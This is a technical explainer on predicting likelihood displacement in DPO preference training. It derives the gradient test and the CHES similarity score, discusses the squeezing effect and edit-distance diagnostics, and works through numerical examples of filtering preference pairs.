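# Predicting likelihood displacement before preference training: diagnostics and data filtering

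## What likelihood displacement is and what a diagnostic must predict

Developers usually finish training a language model by having it learn from comparisons. They collect two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method for training on these pairs, widens the gap between the model's probabilities of giving the chosen and rejected responses. Often it also makes the chosen response less probable than it was before. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can be harmless, but sometimes the lost probability goes to responses with the opposite meaning. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict which pairs will cause harmful displacement, so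 that developers can remove them before training.

### Why the loss can improve while both responses lose

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

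ln π(y|x) = ln π(y₁|x) + ln π(y₂|x, y₁) + ln π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here π is the model, x is the prompt, and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response y. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so long responses reach large negative totals.

DPO grew out of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The exact solution of the older training problem has a known form, and turning the formula round gives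 the reward of a response as β ln [π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is expensive to estimate. But the standard model of human choice that they use, the Bradley-Terry model, depends only on the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the extra term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, written here for one pair with chosen response y+ and rejected response y−:

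loss = −ln σ( β [ (ln π(y+|x) − ln π(y−|x)) − (ln πref(y+|x) − ln πref(y−|x)) ] )

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (often 0.1) controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference. The reference model is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by widening the gap between the model's log-probabilities for y+ and y−. Shifting both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

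For example, a pair's chosen response might start at a log-probability of −20 and its rejected response at −22, with β = 0.1 and the starting model as the reference.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −22 | 2 | 0.69 |
| After training, both fall | −25 | −40 | 15 | 0.24 |
| After training, chosen rises | −17 | −32 | 15 | 0.24 |

The two outcomes have the same loss, so a developer who tracks only the loss cannot tell whether the chosen response has become about 20 times more probable or about 150 times less probable.

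Real runs can look like the middle row. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the log of a run with GPT-2 Medium, a small model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of compared chatbot answers. Between the first pass and the thousandth, the mean chosen log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and the mean rejected log-probability fell from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes is a lot, since Razin and colleagues use only one in their larger experiments, but more than half of the drop in the chosen log-probability had happened by pass 100.

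The chosen response can fall even though every DPO update includes a push to raise it, because the same update also pushes the rejected response down and both pushes act on the same parameters. If the two responses depend on those parameters in similar ways, lowering one lowers the other, and raising one raises the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. On a summarization dataset, they recorded one run in which both log-probabilities rose and another in which both fell. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses widened in both runs.

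### The definition, and where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training that lowered the loss. Displacement has occurred on a dataset if the mean of ln π(y+|x) over all its pairs has fallen, and for a single pair if that pair's own ln π(y+|x) has fallen. Requiring a lower loss excludes runs in which training failed. The definition does not involve the rejected response, although its probability usually falls too.

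The dataset version is an average, so a few steep falls can outweigh many small rises. The pair version matters more for filtering, because filtering keeps or removes each pair separately. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for a tendency of both probabilities to go to zero, which is a stronger claim than a fall. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the fall on held-out test pairs as well as training pairs.

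A model's probabilities over all possible responses add up to one, so any probability the chosen response loses goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they paraphrase it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The DPO loss does not determine which of these happens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two models can improve the same objective while redistributing their probability in very different ways.

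Whether a fall in the chosen response's probability matters also depends on how good that response was. According to Yuan and colleagues, the probability should clearly not fall when the chosen responses were written by a stronger model for a weaker one to learn from, or when they are human demonstrations, such as solutions to mathematics problems. If both responses are samples from a model still in training, the chosen one may just be the less bad of the two, and it is unclear whether its probability should rise or fall.

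### One prompt, one token

The plainest case of catastrophic displacement comes from an experiment by Razin and colleagues on three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B). They first gave each model a short phase of supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given answers. They then trained it with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model would say a given statement. The chosen and rejected responses were one-token answers such as Yes, No or Never. For each pair of answers, they repeated the DPO run on ten randomly picked prompts, training for 100 steps each time, and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose.

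In a talk also titled *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin (2025) gives a typical statement: "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals". The developer wants the model to answer No. When OLMo-1B was trained with No as the chosen answer and Never as the rejected one, its probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over runs. By the fifth step the probability of Yes had risen by about 0.40, so training the model to prefer one form of disagreement over another temporarily made it more likely to agree.

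The rise in Yes was temporary, but the headline result omits this. The same paper lists the tokens that had gained most at steps 5, 25 and 100. By step 25, Yes had dropped off the list for these runs, and nearly all the gain had gone to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which the model treats as separate tokens from the plain "No". Since these tokens mean the same thing as "No", the displacement had become benign. The reported fall of 0.84 is also the largest between any two steps of a run, whereas the definition compares the start with the end. In OLMo-1B's runs with Yes chosen over No, the paper reports a fall in Yes from 0.96 to 0.27, yet its token lists show Yes still 0.18 above its starting value at step 100. These figures are consistent with Yes starting near 0.09, climbing steeply and then partly falling, which the formal definition would not count as displacement.

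The experiment shows that the preferred response's probability can fall with just one training sample and one token per response, even in an eight-billion-parameter model. Earlier papers had attributed the fall to limited model capacity, many training samples or tokens per response, or the SFT phase. Razin and colleagues also repeated the runs without SFT. In OLMo-1B, the drop in the probability of "No" shrank to 0.13, and no token of opposite meaning was among those that gained notable probability. But when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to practically zero. SFT evidently changes the size of the effect but is not needed to produce it.

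### Diagnostics and their costs

In most of the literature, the suspected cause of likelihood displacement is similarity between the two responses in a pair, such as the near-synonyms "No" and "Never". *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the papers proposing this cause measure similarity with different metrics. That is one reason why there are several diagnostics, which differ considerably in how much compute they need.

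The diagnostics that need the least compute compare the two responses as strings, for example by counting the token edits needed to turn one into the other. They don't use a model, so they give a pair the same score whichever model is being trained, though the same pair may affect two models quite differently.

Other scores use the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes from the text so far and uses to predict the next token. The main one is the CHES score of Razin and colleagues. The developer computes it with one forward pass over the dataset, running the starting model once on every pair without updating it. The scores are specific to that model, so the developer has to recompute them for a different starting model.

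Gradient tests measure the mechanism more directly. For each pair, the developer computes the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, then checks whether their inner product exceeds the squared length of the chosen gradient. If it does, a small DPO step on that pair lowers the chosen log-probability, as Yuan and colleagues derived. The test needs backward passes, which take more compute than forward passes, and each gradient has one entry per parameter, or eight billion for Llama-3-8B. The result is also strictly valid only for the first step, because the gradients change as the model does.

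Finally, the developer can log the chosen log-probability during training. This measures displacement directly instead of through a proxy, but it requires all or part of a training run. By the time displacement shows up in the log, the damage in that run has already begun, and the usual averaged curve does not show which pairs are responsible.

### Three questions for a diagnostic

The narrowest test of a diagnostic, and the easiest to run, is whether it predicts the fall in chosen log-probability. This involves scoring the pairs, training the model, and checking whether the high-scoring pairs fell furthest. However, Razin and colleagues prove, for one-token responses, that other samples in the dataset can deepen a pair's fall, most obviously when the response chosen for one prompt is the one rejected for another. A score computed from a pair in isolation does not include the influence of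 other samples, so even a good score will miss part of the effect.

A diagnostic can predict how far the preferred response's probability falls without predicting harm. In the single-token runs, Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes over No, and the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the main gainers were other spellings of yes. Gemma-2B was trained to prefer No over Never, and the probability of No fell by only 0.21, but "yes" and "Yeah" were among the gainers. A diagnostic that ranked these two cases correctly by the size of the fall would rank them backwards by harm. Such errors are to be expected, because scores of this kind use the chosen and rejected responses but not the third response that gains the probability. Razin and colleagues concede that for longer responses it is hard to describe in general which ones gain. Harm therefore has to be measured separately, for example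 through refusal rates or benchmark results. Mathematics is a partial exception because only a few responses to a problem are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. Several earlier papers found that DPO tends to hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning.

Another test is whether removing the flagged pairs helps. A diagnostic could pass the other two tests and still fail this one. Removing pairs shrinks the dataset, and pairs with similar responses may contain the fine distinctions that the developer wants the model to learn. A fair trial has to compare filtering with dropping the same number of pairs at random, and with keeping all the pairs and adding an SFT term, an extra part of the loss that directly raises the chosen log-probability. The SFT term is a serious alternative to filtering. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used one and found that the chosen reward stayed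 flat, though it did not test whether displacement would have appeared without the term.

Success on this last question does not require the chosen log-probability to stop falling. Ordinary DPO on a safety dataset lowered refusal rates. When Razin and colleagues filtered the dataset by a version of their score, refusal rates recovered, although the chosen log-probability still fell.

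## From the training gradient to a similarity score on hidden embeddings

CHES, the score used in that filtering trial, comes from a calculation about a single training step. The calculation starts from the gradient of a log-probability, which has one number for each model parameter, giving how fast the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Here g+ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, ln π(y+|x), and g− is the gradient of the rejected response's, ln π(y−|x).

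### The gradient test

Each training step moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. For the DPO loss on one pair, the move is

change in parameters = η β c (g+ − g−)

where η is the step size and β is the constant from the DPO loss. The factor c lies between 0 and 1, and it shrinks as the model's gap between the two responses grows beyond the reference model's gap. At the first step the model and the reference are normally identical, so c is 0.5 for every pair.

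A small move changes a log-probability by roughly the inner product of its gradient with the move (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up the results). This gives

change in ln π(y+|x) ≈ η β c ( ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩ )

change in ln π(y−|x) ≈ η β c ( ⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g−‖² )

Since ηβc is positive, the sign depends only on the bracket. The chosen log-probability falls when ⟨g+, g−⟩ exceeds ‖g+‖². This condition is the gradient test. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the gap, ηβc‖g+ − g−‖², which cannot be negative, so the loss improves whether the chosen log-probability rises or falls.

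Yuan and colleagues pair this test with a matching condition for the rejected response, whose log-probability falls as long as the inner product is below ‖g−‖². If the inner product lies between the two squared lengths, both log-probabilities fall when the rejected gradient is longer and rise when the chosen gradient is longer.

Displacement depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. The inner product equals the cosine of that angle times both lengths, so the chosen log-probability falls when the cosine exceeds ‖g+‖/‖g−‖. If the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one, a cosine of 0.6 is enough. If the rejected gradient is no longer than the chosen one, the ratio is at least 1, which a cosine cannot exceed, so even very similar responses don't cause displacement. In practice, Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer.

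The threshold also depends on the loss. Razin and colleagues show that an SFT term with weight λ adds λ‖g+‖² to the upward push on the chosen response. The chosen log-probability then falls only if ⟨g+, g−⟩ exceeds (1 + λ/βc)‖g+‖². At the start of training with β = 0.1, a weight of 0.05 doubles the threshold. SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides each log-probability by the length of its response, gives the same test with g+/n+ and g−/n− in place of g+ and g−, where n+ and n− are the two responses' token counts. A pair that lowers the chosen log-probability under DPO may therefore raise it under SimPO.

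### How the condition fared in experiments

Yuan and colleagues built a sentiment task to test the condition on GPT-2 small. Each prompt is a short statement, such as "1 week to my Birthday!". The chosen response names the statement's sentiment correctly, and the rejected response names the opposite one. The responses come in several styles, including a single word ("Positive"), a short phrase ("Positive sentiment.") and a longer one ("Positive sentiment based on my judgement.").

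The two responses differ in one word, and all the words after it are the same. When both responses have the same token in nearly the same context, the gradients for that token are nearly equal, which raises the inner product. So the more shared words follow the differing word, the further the chosen log-probability should fall.

The chosen log-probability rose with single-word responses, fell with the short phrase, and fell further with the longer one. The cosine between the gradients soon turned negative for single words, but it was positive for the phrases and higher for the longer phrase. Yuan and colleagues also compared the gradients token by token, using responses that shared words before and after the contrasting word. The inner product was negative between "positive" and "negative", while the cosine was close to 1 for some of the shared tokens.

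The threshold was less reliable. With both phrases, the inner product did not exceed ‖g+‖², so the test predicted that the chosen log-probability would rise, but it fell. A developer filtering with this test would have kept the pairs that caused displacement. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation is too loose near the threshold because it treats the log-probability as linear over each step. On this evidence, the quantity is better suited to ranking pairs than to classifying them as safe or unsafe.

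The runs on larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B, compared losses instead of preference pairs. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall. The chosen response's log-probability rose under losses that explicitly reward a high value for it, as the generalized condition predicts. These results support the algebra, but they don't show that the test can identify the harmful pairs within a dataset.

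### Treating hidden embeddings as parameters

Razin and colleagues simplified the model to look for a quantity that takes less compute to calculate. A language model computes a hidden embedding h from the text so far, then multiplies h by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the products, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one.

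Almost all the complexity is in the network that computes h. Razin and colleagues drop that network and treat every hidden embedding as a free parameter that training updates directly, like W. Theorists call this the unconstrained features model and have used it to study other behavior of deep networks.

In the simplified model, the gradients have short formulas. Let h_k be the embedding from which the model predicts the token at position k of a response. Let e_k be the error in that prediction, a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. Its entry for the token that actually comes next is 1 minus that token's predicted probability, and every other entry is minus the predicted probability of the token in question. The gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to W is the sum of e_k h_kᵀ over all positions. For the chosen and rejected gradients, this gives

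⟨g+, g−⟩, counting only W = Σ_k Σ_j ⟨e+_k, e−_j⟩ ⟨h+_k, h−_j⟩

where k runs over the positions of the chosen response and j over those of the rejected one. The squared length ‖g+‖² has the same form, with both positions taken from the chosen response. Subtracting it gives the quantity in the theorem of Razin and colleagues for responses of many tokens:

Σ_k Σ_j α−(k, j) ⟨h+_k, h−_j⟩ − Σ_k Σ_i α+(k, i) ⟨h+_k, h+_i⟩

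The coefficients α− and α+ are inner products of the error vectors. Each error vector has length at most √2, so every coefficient lies between −2 and 2. The chosen log-probability falls faster when the whole expression is larger, other things being equal.

The last step sets every coefficient to one. The double sums then collapse into products of simple sums. If S+ is the sum of all the hidden embeddings for the chosen response and S− the sum for the rejected response, what remains is

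CHES = ⟨S+, S−⟩ − ‖S+‖²

This has the same form as the gradient test, with a summed embedding of a few thousand entries in place of each gradient.

### What the last step discards

Razin and colleagues justify setting the coefficients to one by reporting that they are mostly positive for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They checked only the signs of the coefficients. When a coefficient is negative, similarity between the embeddings has the opposite effect to the one CHES assumes.

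The coefficients vary widely in size because an error vector is short when the model predicts a token well. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.99, the coefficient of that position with itself is at most 0.0002. If it gave the token a probability of 0.1, the coefficient is at least 0.81, about 4,000 times larger. CHES weights both positions equally, so a long response of mostly predictable text can dominate the score while contributing little to the gradient.

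The exact coefficients also need no backward pass, since the model's predicted probabilities determine them. But computing them requires comparing vocabulary-sized vectors for every pair of positions, which takes far more computation than summing embeddings.

CHES also omits the terms that involve the rows of W. These terms arise because the model predicts the first token of both responses from the same embedding, that of the prompt alone. One of them lowers the chosen response's probability when the two first tokens have similar rows in W. Another depends on how the rows of other probable tokens align with the difference between those two rows. A further omitted term is never negative and raises the chosen response's probability.

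For one-token responses, the omitted terms determine the result entirely. Both responses have the same single embedding, so S+ equals S− and CHES is exactly zero for every prompt and model, whether the preference is No over Never or Yes over No. CHES therefore cannot rank the single-token runs in which Razin and colleagues first demonstrated catastrophic displacement. In those runs, the embedding part of the formula can only raise the chosen token's probability, so in the simplified model the fall must come from the rows of W.

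The rows of W also determine which token gains probability. For one-token responses, the log-probability of any third token z grows with ⟨W_z, W_y+ − W_y−⟩, where W_z is the row for z. The rows for No and Never probably have much in common, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference can then point in a direction that has little to do with disagreement, so a token of opposite meaning can have a large inner product with it. Razin and colleagues found that a large part of the difference was often perpendicular to the chosen token's row, which fits this explanation. They derive a similar formula for longer responses, but they could not establish the typical signs of its coefficients, so it gives no usable score for harm.

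### The two scores on a small example

The length-normalized version of CHES uses mean embeddings instead of sums. With m+ = S+/n+ and m− = S−/n−,

length-normalized CHES = ⟨m+, m−⟩ − ‖m+‖²

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, a chosen response of two tokens has S+ = (3, 1), and a rejected response of four tokens has S− = (4, 2). Then ⟨S+, S−⟩ is 3·4 + 1·2 = 14 and ‖S+‖² is 9 + 1 = 10, so the raw score is 14 − 10 = +4. The means are m+ = (1.5, 0.5) and m− = (1, 0.5). Their inner product is 1.75 and ‖m+‖² is 2.5, so the normalized score is 1.75 − 2.5 = −0.75.

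| | Raw CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
|---|---|---|
| Two-token response chosen | +4 | −0.75 |
| Four-token response chosen | −6 | +0.5 |

A higher score predicts more displacement, so the two versions give different predictions for this pair. Their predictions also differ if an annotator prefers the other response, as the second row shows. Both versions are asymmetric because they subtract the squared length for the chosen response only.

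The word "similarity" in the name is a little misleading, because two identical responses score exactly zero. So do two responses of equal length that differ only in their last token, since the sums include only the embeddings that come before each token. The raw score is positive only if the component of S− in the direction of S+ is greater than the length of S+. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected response's sum, S−, points the same way as S+ and is longer, much as the gradient test requires a longer rejected gradient.

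### How length enters the raw score

The easiest way for S− to be bigger is to have more tokens. If both responses have the same mean embedding m, then S+ = n+m and S− = n−m, and the raw score becomes

CHES = n+n−‖m‖² − n+²‖m‖² = n+(n− − n+)‖m‖²

The normalized score for such a pair is zero, but the raw score is positive if the rejected response is longer and negative if the chosen one is. For example, the raw score is 10,000‖m‖² with 100 chosen and 200 rejected tokens, and −20,000‖m‖² with the lengths swapped.

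In general, the raw score splits into two parts:

CHES = n+n− × (length-normalized CHES) + n+(n− − n+)‖m+‖²

For the small example, this gives 8 × (−0.75) + 2 × 2 × 2.5 = −6 + 10 = 4. The length difference outweighs the comparison of the means and reverses the sign.

Real embeddings are close enough to this case for the length term to matter. Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so each extra token in the rejected response usually raises the score. Among the pairs they inspected, the longer response was often the rejected one when the score was high and the chosen one when it was low.

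This dependence on length partly reflects how DPO works. DPO uses summed log-probabilities, so a longer rejected response contributes more terms to the gradient and can lower the chosen response's probability more. Some sensitivity to length may well help predict the fall, but it biases filtering, because removing the high scorers removes pairs with long rejected responses. In most of the remaining pairs, the chosen response is the longer one, and the model could learn that longer answers are better. Razin and colleagues used the normalized score in their filtering trial to avoid this bias.

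The normalized score does not follow from their theorem about DPO, however. The same steps produce it for SimPO, whose gradient test divides each gradient by response length. For a developer training with ordinary DPO, normalization is a practical correction that experiments have to justify.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) instead attributes the fall mainly to the downward push on the rejected response, which it says does the most damage when that response was already improbable.

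When training pushes down the probability of a rejected token, the softmax gradient lowers that token's logit and raises the logit of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most probable of them gets the biggest increase. Because the probabilities have to add up to one, tokens whose logits rise only slightly can end up less probable than before.

For example, the model's top token might have a probability of 0.80, the chosen token 0.15 and the rejected token 0.05. One push down on the rejected token, with step size 1 applied directly to the logits, lowers its probability to 0.01. The chosen token also falls, to 0.09, and the top token rises to 0.90. But the chosen token can rise if the rejected token starts out probable. With the top token at 0.40, the chosen at 0.15 and the rejected at 0.45, the same push frees enough probability to raise the chosen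 token to 0.17.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for simple classifiers that the rejected label loses probability and the label that was already most probable gains it. They also report that squeezing tends to be stronger when the model's distribution is more concentrated and when the rejected label is less likely. In their DPO experiments, every response they tracked became less probable, including variants of the chosen and rejected responses. They infer that the probability went to whatever the model already favored, which might also explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

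This account suggests another diagnostic, the starting log-probability of the rejected response. Computing it takes almost no extra compute, because DPO needs the reference model's log-probabilities anyway. A developer would probably use the per-token average, since the total mostly reflects length. The account also implies that on-policy pairs, whose responses the model generated, should be safer than pairs written by people or other models, since a model rarely samples text to which it assigns very low probability.

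*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a consistent result from a DPO run on Pythia-410M, a small model. Probability concentrated on high-confidence outputs while the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, and regions that were already improbable lost a disproportionate amount. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, ties squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. In principle, the factor c should make DPO push less on such pairs, but the paper argues that this reduction is often too weak. At the first step there is no reduction, because c measures progress relative to the reference model and so starts at 0.5 however improbable the rejected response is.

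### The dispute over squeezing

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing, as Ren and Sutherland analyze it, cannot produce displacement. The analysis concerns one-token responses and a model whose hidden embedding stays fixed, so only W changes. In each step, DPO pushes the rejected token down and the chosen token up. Each push shifts all the logits in proportion to the current probabilities, but the two shifts have opposite signs and cancel, leaving only an increase in the chosen token's logit and an equal decrease in the rejected token's.

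In the first example above, the full DPO step therefore leaves the top token's logit unchanged, and the chosen token's probability rises from 0.15 to 0.33 instead of falling to 0.09. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen log-probability never decreases in this setting. Yuan and colleagues found a compatible result for a model with fixed embeddings and one-token responses that spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. The inner product of the gradients is then negative, so the chosen token's probability rises.

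The proof is sound but covers only the simplest case, where the shifts cancel because the model predicts both tokens from the same context. After two longer responses diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different contexts, and nothing cancels the downward push on the rejected response's tokens. That push moves probability among possible continuations of the rejected text. It can lower the chosen response's probability only through the parameters that both contexts share. In the simplified model, the inner products of the hidden embeddings measure how much of the push carries over.

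The two accounts may therefore be complementary. The coefficient α− depends on the error vector for the rejected token, which is longest when the model assigned that token a very low probability and concentrated its probability on another. CHES sets the coefficients to one, which discards the information that Ren and Sutherland regard as most important. A score that kept that information would combine both ideas.

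Ren and Sutherland have not answered the proof directly. In the version published at ICLR 2025, they acknowledge that squeezing becomes more complicated once training applies both pushes to whole sequences. They add that the conclusions of Razin and colleagues "align with ours well" and leave a fuller analysis to future work. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) keeps the squeezing effect as an explanation for DPO's behavior. Ren also extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and uses influence scores to find tokens in bad responses that training should not penalize.

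One result counts against relying on the rejected response's starting log-probability alone. Training with DPO on the safety dataset of on-policy pairs lowered refusal rates and caused severe displacement, even though the model had generated the rejected responses itself. Razin and colleagues did not compare the starting log-probability with CHES, so their experiments do not show how well it would have ranked the pairs.

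### One instant and one pair at a time

Like the gradient test, the theorem behind CHES describes the change at a single moment. But a developer computes the score once, before training, and uses it to predict the result of many steps, during which the embeddings and coefficients change. Even an exact calculation at step zero could therefore wrongly predict the final outcome.

Treating the embeddings as free parameters is a further simplification, because it assumes that training on one text leaves the embeddings of all other texts unchanged. In a real network the same weights produce every embedding, so an update for one response also moves the embeddings of others. Razin and colleagues list the omission of the network's architecture as one limitation of their theory and rely on experiments to show that the score still works.

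The formulas for CHES also assume a dataset with only one pair. For larger datasets, Razin and colleagues have a theorem about one-token responses. Take a prompt A with the chosen answer No, and suppose another pair in the dataset, for prompt B, has Yes chosen over Maybe. The effect of B's pair on No at prompt A is a positive factor times ⟨h_A, h_B⟩, the inner product of the two prompts' embeddings, times a coefficient. The coefficient adds up the following parts:

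- plus 1 if both pairs have the same chosen answer
- minus 1 if A's chosen answer is B's rejected answer
- plus the probability that the model gives B's rejected answer at prompt A
- minus the probability that it gives B's chosen answer at prompt A

If the model at prompt A gives Yes a probability of 0.3 and Maybe 0.1, the coefficient is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. In the dataset of statements that Razin and colleagues used for their single-token runs, the inner products between prompts were positive for all three models. So B's pair pushes No down at prompt A, although the two pairs do not contradict each other. It also moves probability at prompt A toward Yes, the opposite of what the developer wants. If B's pair had been Yes over No, and the model had given No a probability of 0.5 at prompt A, the coefficient would have been −1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8.

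Each such effect is small, but in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, a pair's own contribution to the change in its chosen response's log-probability is only one term among 10,000. The others may well outweigh it, especially if many prompts resemble one another. This helps to explain the finding in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) that the change in log-probabilities depends on the size and composition of the dataset, as well as on the model's capacity and starting point.

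Per-pair scores miss these effects, but a version of the gradient test could in principle include them. A developer could take the inner product of g+ with the update for the whole dataset, instead of comparing g+ with the gradient of the rejected response in the same pair. This would give the first-order change in each chosen log-probability, including all interactions, but it would require at least one full backward pass over the data.

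The interactions also complicate filtering. Training on a high-scoring pair may raise the likelihood of other pairs' chosen responses, for instance because they share the same chosen answer, and removing the pair removes that benefit. A low-scoring pair may lower the likelihood of many other chosen responses. The effect of removing many pairs is therefore not the sum of their individual predicted effects, and the remaining pairs may behave differently than their scores implied before filtering.

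## Token overlap and edit distance as warning signs

Comparing the two responses as text takes far less compute than CHES or the gradient test. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary of *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues observed that the chosen log-probability fell during DPO on datasets whose paired responses were only a few edits apart. If the same holds for individual pairs, a developer could find the risky ones by counting the tokens that differ.

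### Counting what two responses share

The edit distance between two responses, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the number of tokens in the longer response gives a normalized edit distance between 0 (identical) and 1, with lower values meaning more overlap.

Two simpler measures are the length of the shared prefix, which is the number of tokens before the first difference, and the number of shared tokens in any order. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the second by adding up the smaller of each token's counts in the two responses. The table gives both measures as a share of the longer response's length and treats each word, number and symbol as one token.

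| Chosen | Rejected | Normalized edit distance | Shared prefix | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 5 = 17 pens in total | 12 + 5 = 18 pens in total | 0.13 | 50% | 88% |
| So 12 + 5 = 17 pens in total | 12 + 5 = 18 pens in total | 0.22 | 0% | 78% |
| the answer is 17 | the answer is 18 | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| 17 is the answer | 18 is the answer | 0.25 | 0% | 75% |
| I cannot help with that | We have to decline this | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

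In the first pair, one substitution among eight tokens gives a distance of 1/8, or 0.13. Adding "So" to the front of the chosen response removes the shared prefix but changes the edit distance by only one. The values also depend on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that splits numbers into digits would turn each response in the first pair into ten tokens and lower the distance to 0.10.

### What DPO does before, at and after the difference

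Yuan and colleagues work out the effect of one DPO step on two responses of equal length that differ in a single token, using an assumption from Pal and colleagues. They treat the model's logits as the parameters that training adjusts directly. The first pair in the table illustrates the argument.

The tokens before the responses differ, "12 + 5 =", are the same in both and follow the same text. DPO pushes their probability up for the chosen response and down by the same amount for the rejected one, so the two pushes cancel.

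At the difference, the model predicts "17" and "18" from the same context. If their probabilities are p and q, the step changes the log-probability of "17" in proportion to 1 − p + q, which is never negative. (Yuan and colleagues print the expression as 1 + p − q, which appears to be a sign error. Their version is never negative either, so their conclusion about the direction stands.)

The tokens after the difference are the same, but "pens" follows "17" in one response and "18" in the other. DPO pushes "pens" up in the first context and down in the second. With a softmax, each push is larger when the model gave the token a lower probability, so the downward push is larger if the model was less sure of "pens" after "18", the wrong number. Suppose "pens" has probability a after "17" and b after "18", and a single alternative token takes the remaining probability each time. The log-probability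 of "pens" in the chosen response changes in proportion to −2(1 − a)(a − b), which is negative whenever a is greater than b.

For example, take p = 0.5, q = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, and suppose that "in" and "total" have the same a and b as "pens".

| Part of the chosen response | Change in log-probability, up to a common factor |
|---|---|
| 12 + 5 = | 0 |
| 17 | +0.80 |
| pens in total | −0.04 for each token, −0.12 in all |

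The chosen response's total log-probability still rises, and the shared ending would need more than 20 such tokens to reverse this. But the rise at the differing token shrinks as the model learns the preference. By the time p is 0.99 and q is 0.005, the rise is only 0.015, so a single shared token that loses 0.04 outweighs it. This may be why even a short phrase lowered the chosen log-probability in the GPT-2 sentiment runs.

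### The assumptions behind the argument

Pal and colleagues assume that each shared later token is at least as probable after the chosen token as after the rejected one, and that every other token is at most as probable. This is plausible when the rejected token is an obvious mistake. It could fail when the model wrote the rejected response and a person then corrected one word, because the shared tokens may be more probable after the model's own word than after the correction. If b then exceeds a, the sign reverses and the shared tokens gain probability.

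The formula also adds the two pushes on "pens" as though both acted on the same logits. In a real network, the contexts ending in "17" and "18" have different hidden embeddings, so a push in one only partly carries over to the other. If nothing carried over, "pens" in the chosen response would receive only its own upward push, and its probability would rise. The argument therefore depends on the two contexts having similar embeddings. CHES is meant to measure this similarity, while using edit distance relies on the assumption that similar text has similar embeddings.

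Even where the assumptions hold, normalized edit distance fits the theory only loosely because it ignores position. The third and fourth pairs in the table have the same distance, but "the answer is 17" has no shared tokens after the difference and "17 is the answer" has three, so only the latter should lose probability through this mechanism. Under the theory, a long shared prefix is not a warning sign, because the pushes on those tokens cancel. The number of shared tokens after the first difference would fit the theory more closely than any of the three measures.

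### Comparisons between datasets

Pal and colleagues' observation is about whole datasets, which differ in subject, length and writing style as well as in edit distance. A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses on a dataset with small edit distances is therefore weak evidence that edit distance can rank the pairs within that dataset by their risk of displacement.

DPO-Positive, the loss they propose, does not require measuring overlap. It adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model, and otherwise behaves like DPO. It was among the losses that raised the chosen log-probability in the larger-model runs by Yuan and colleagues, but that result does not show whether small edit distances caused likelihood displacement.

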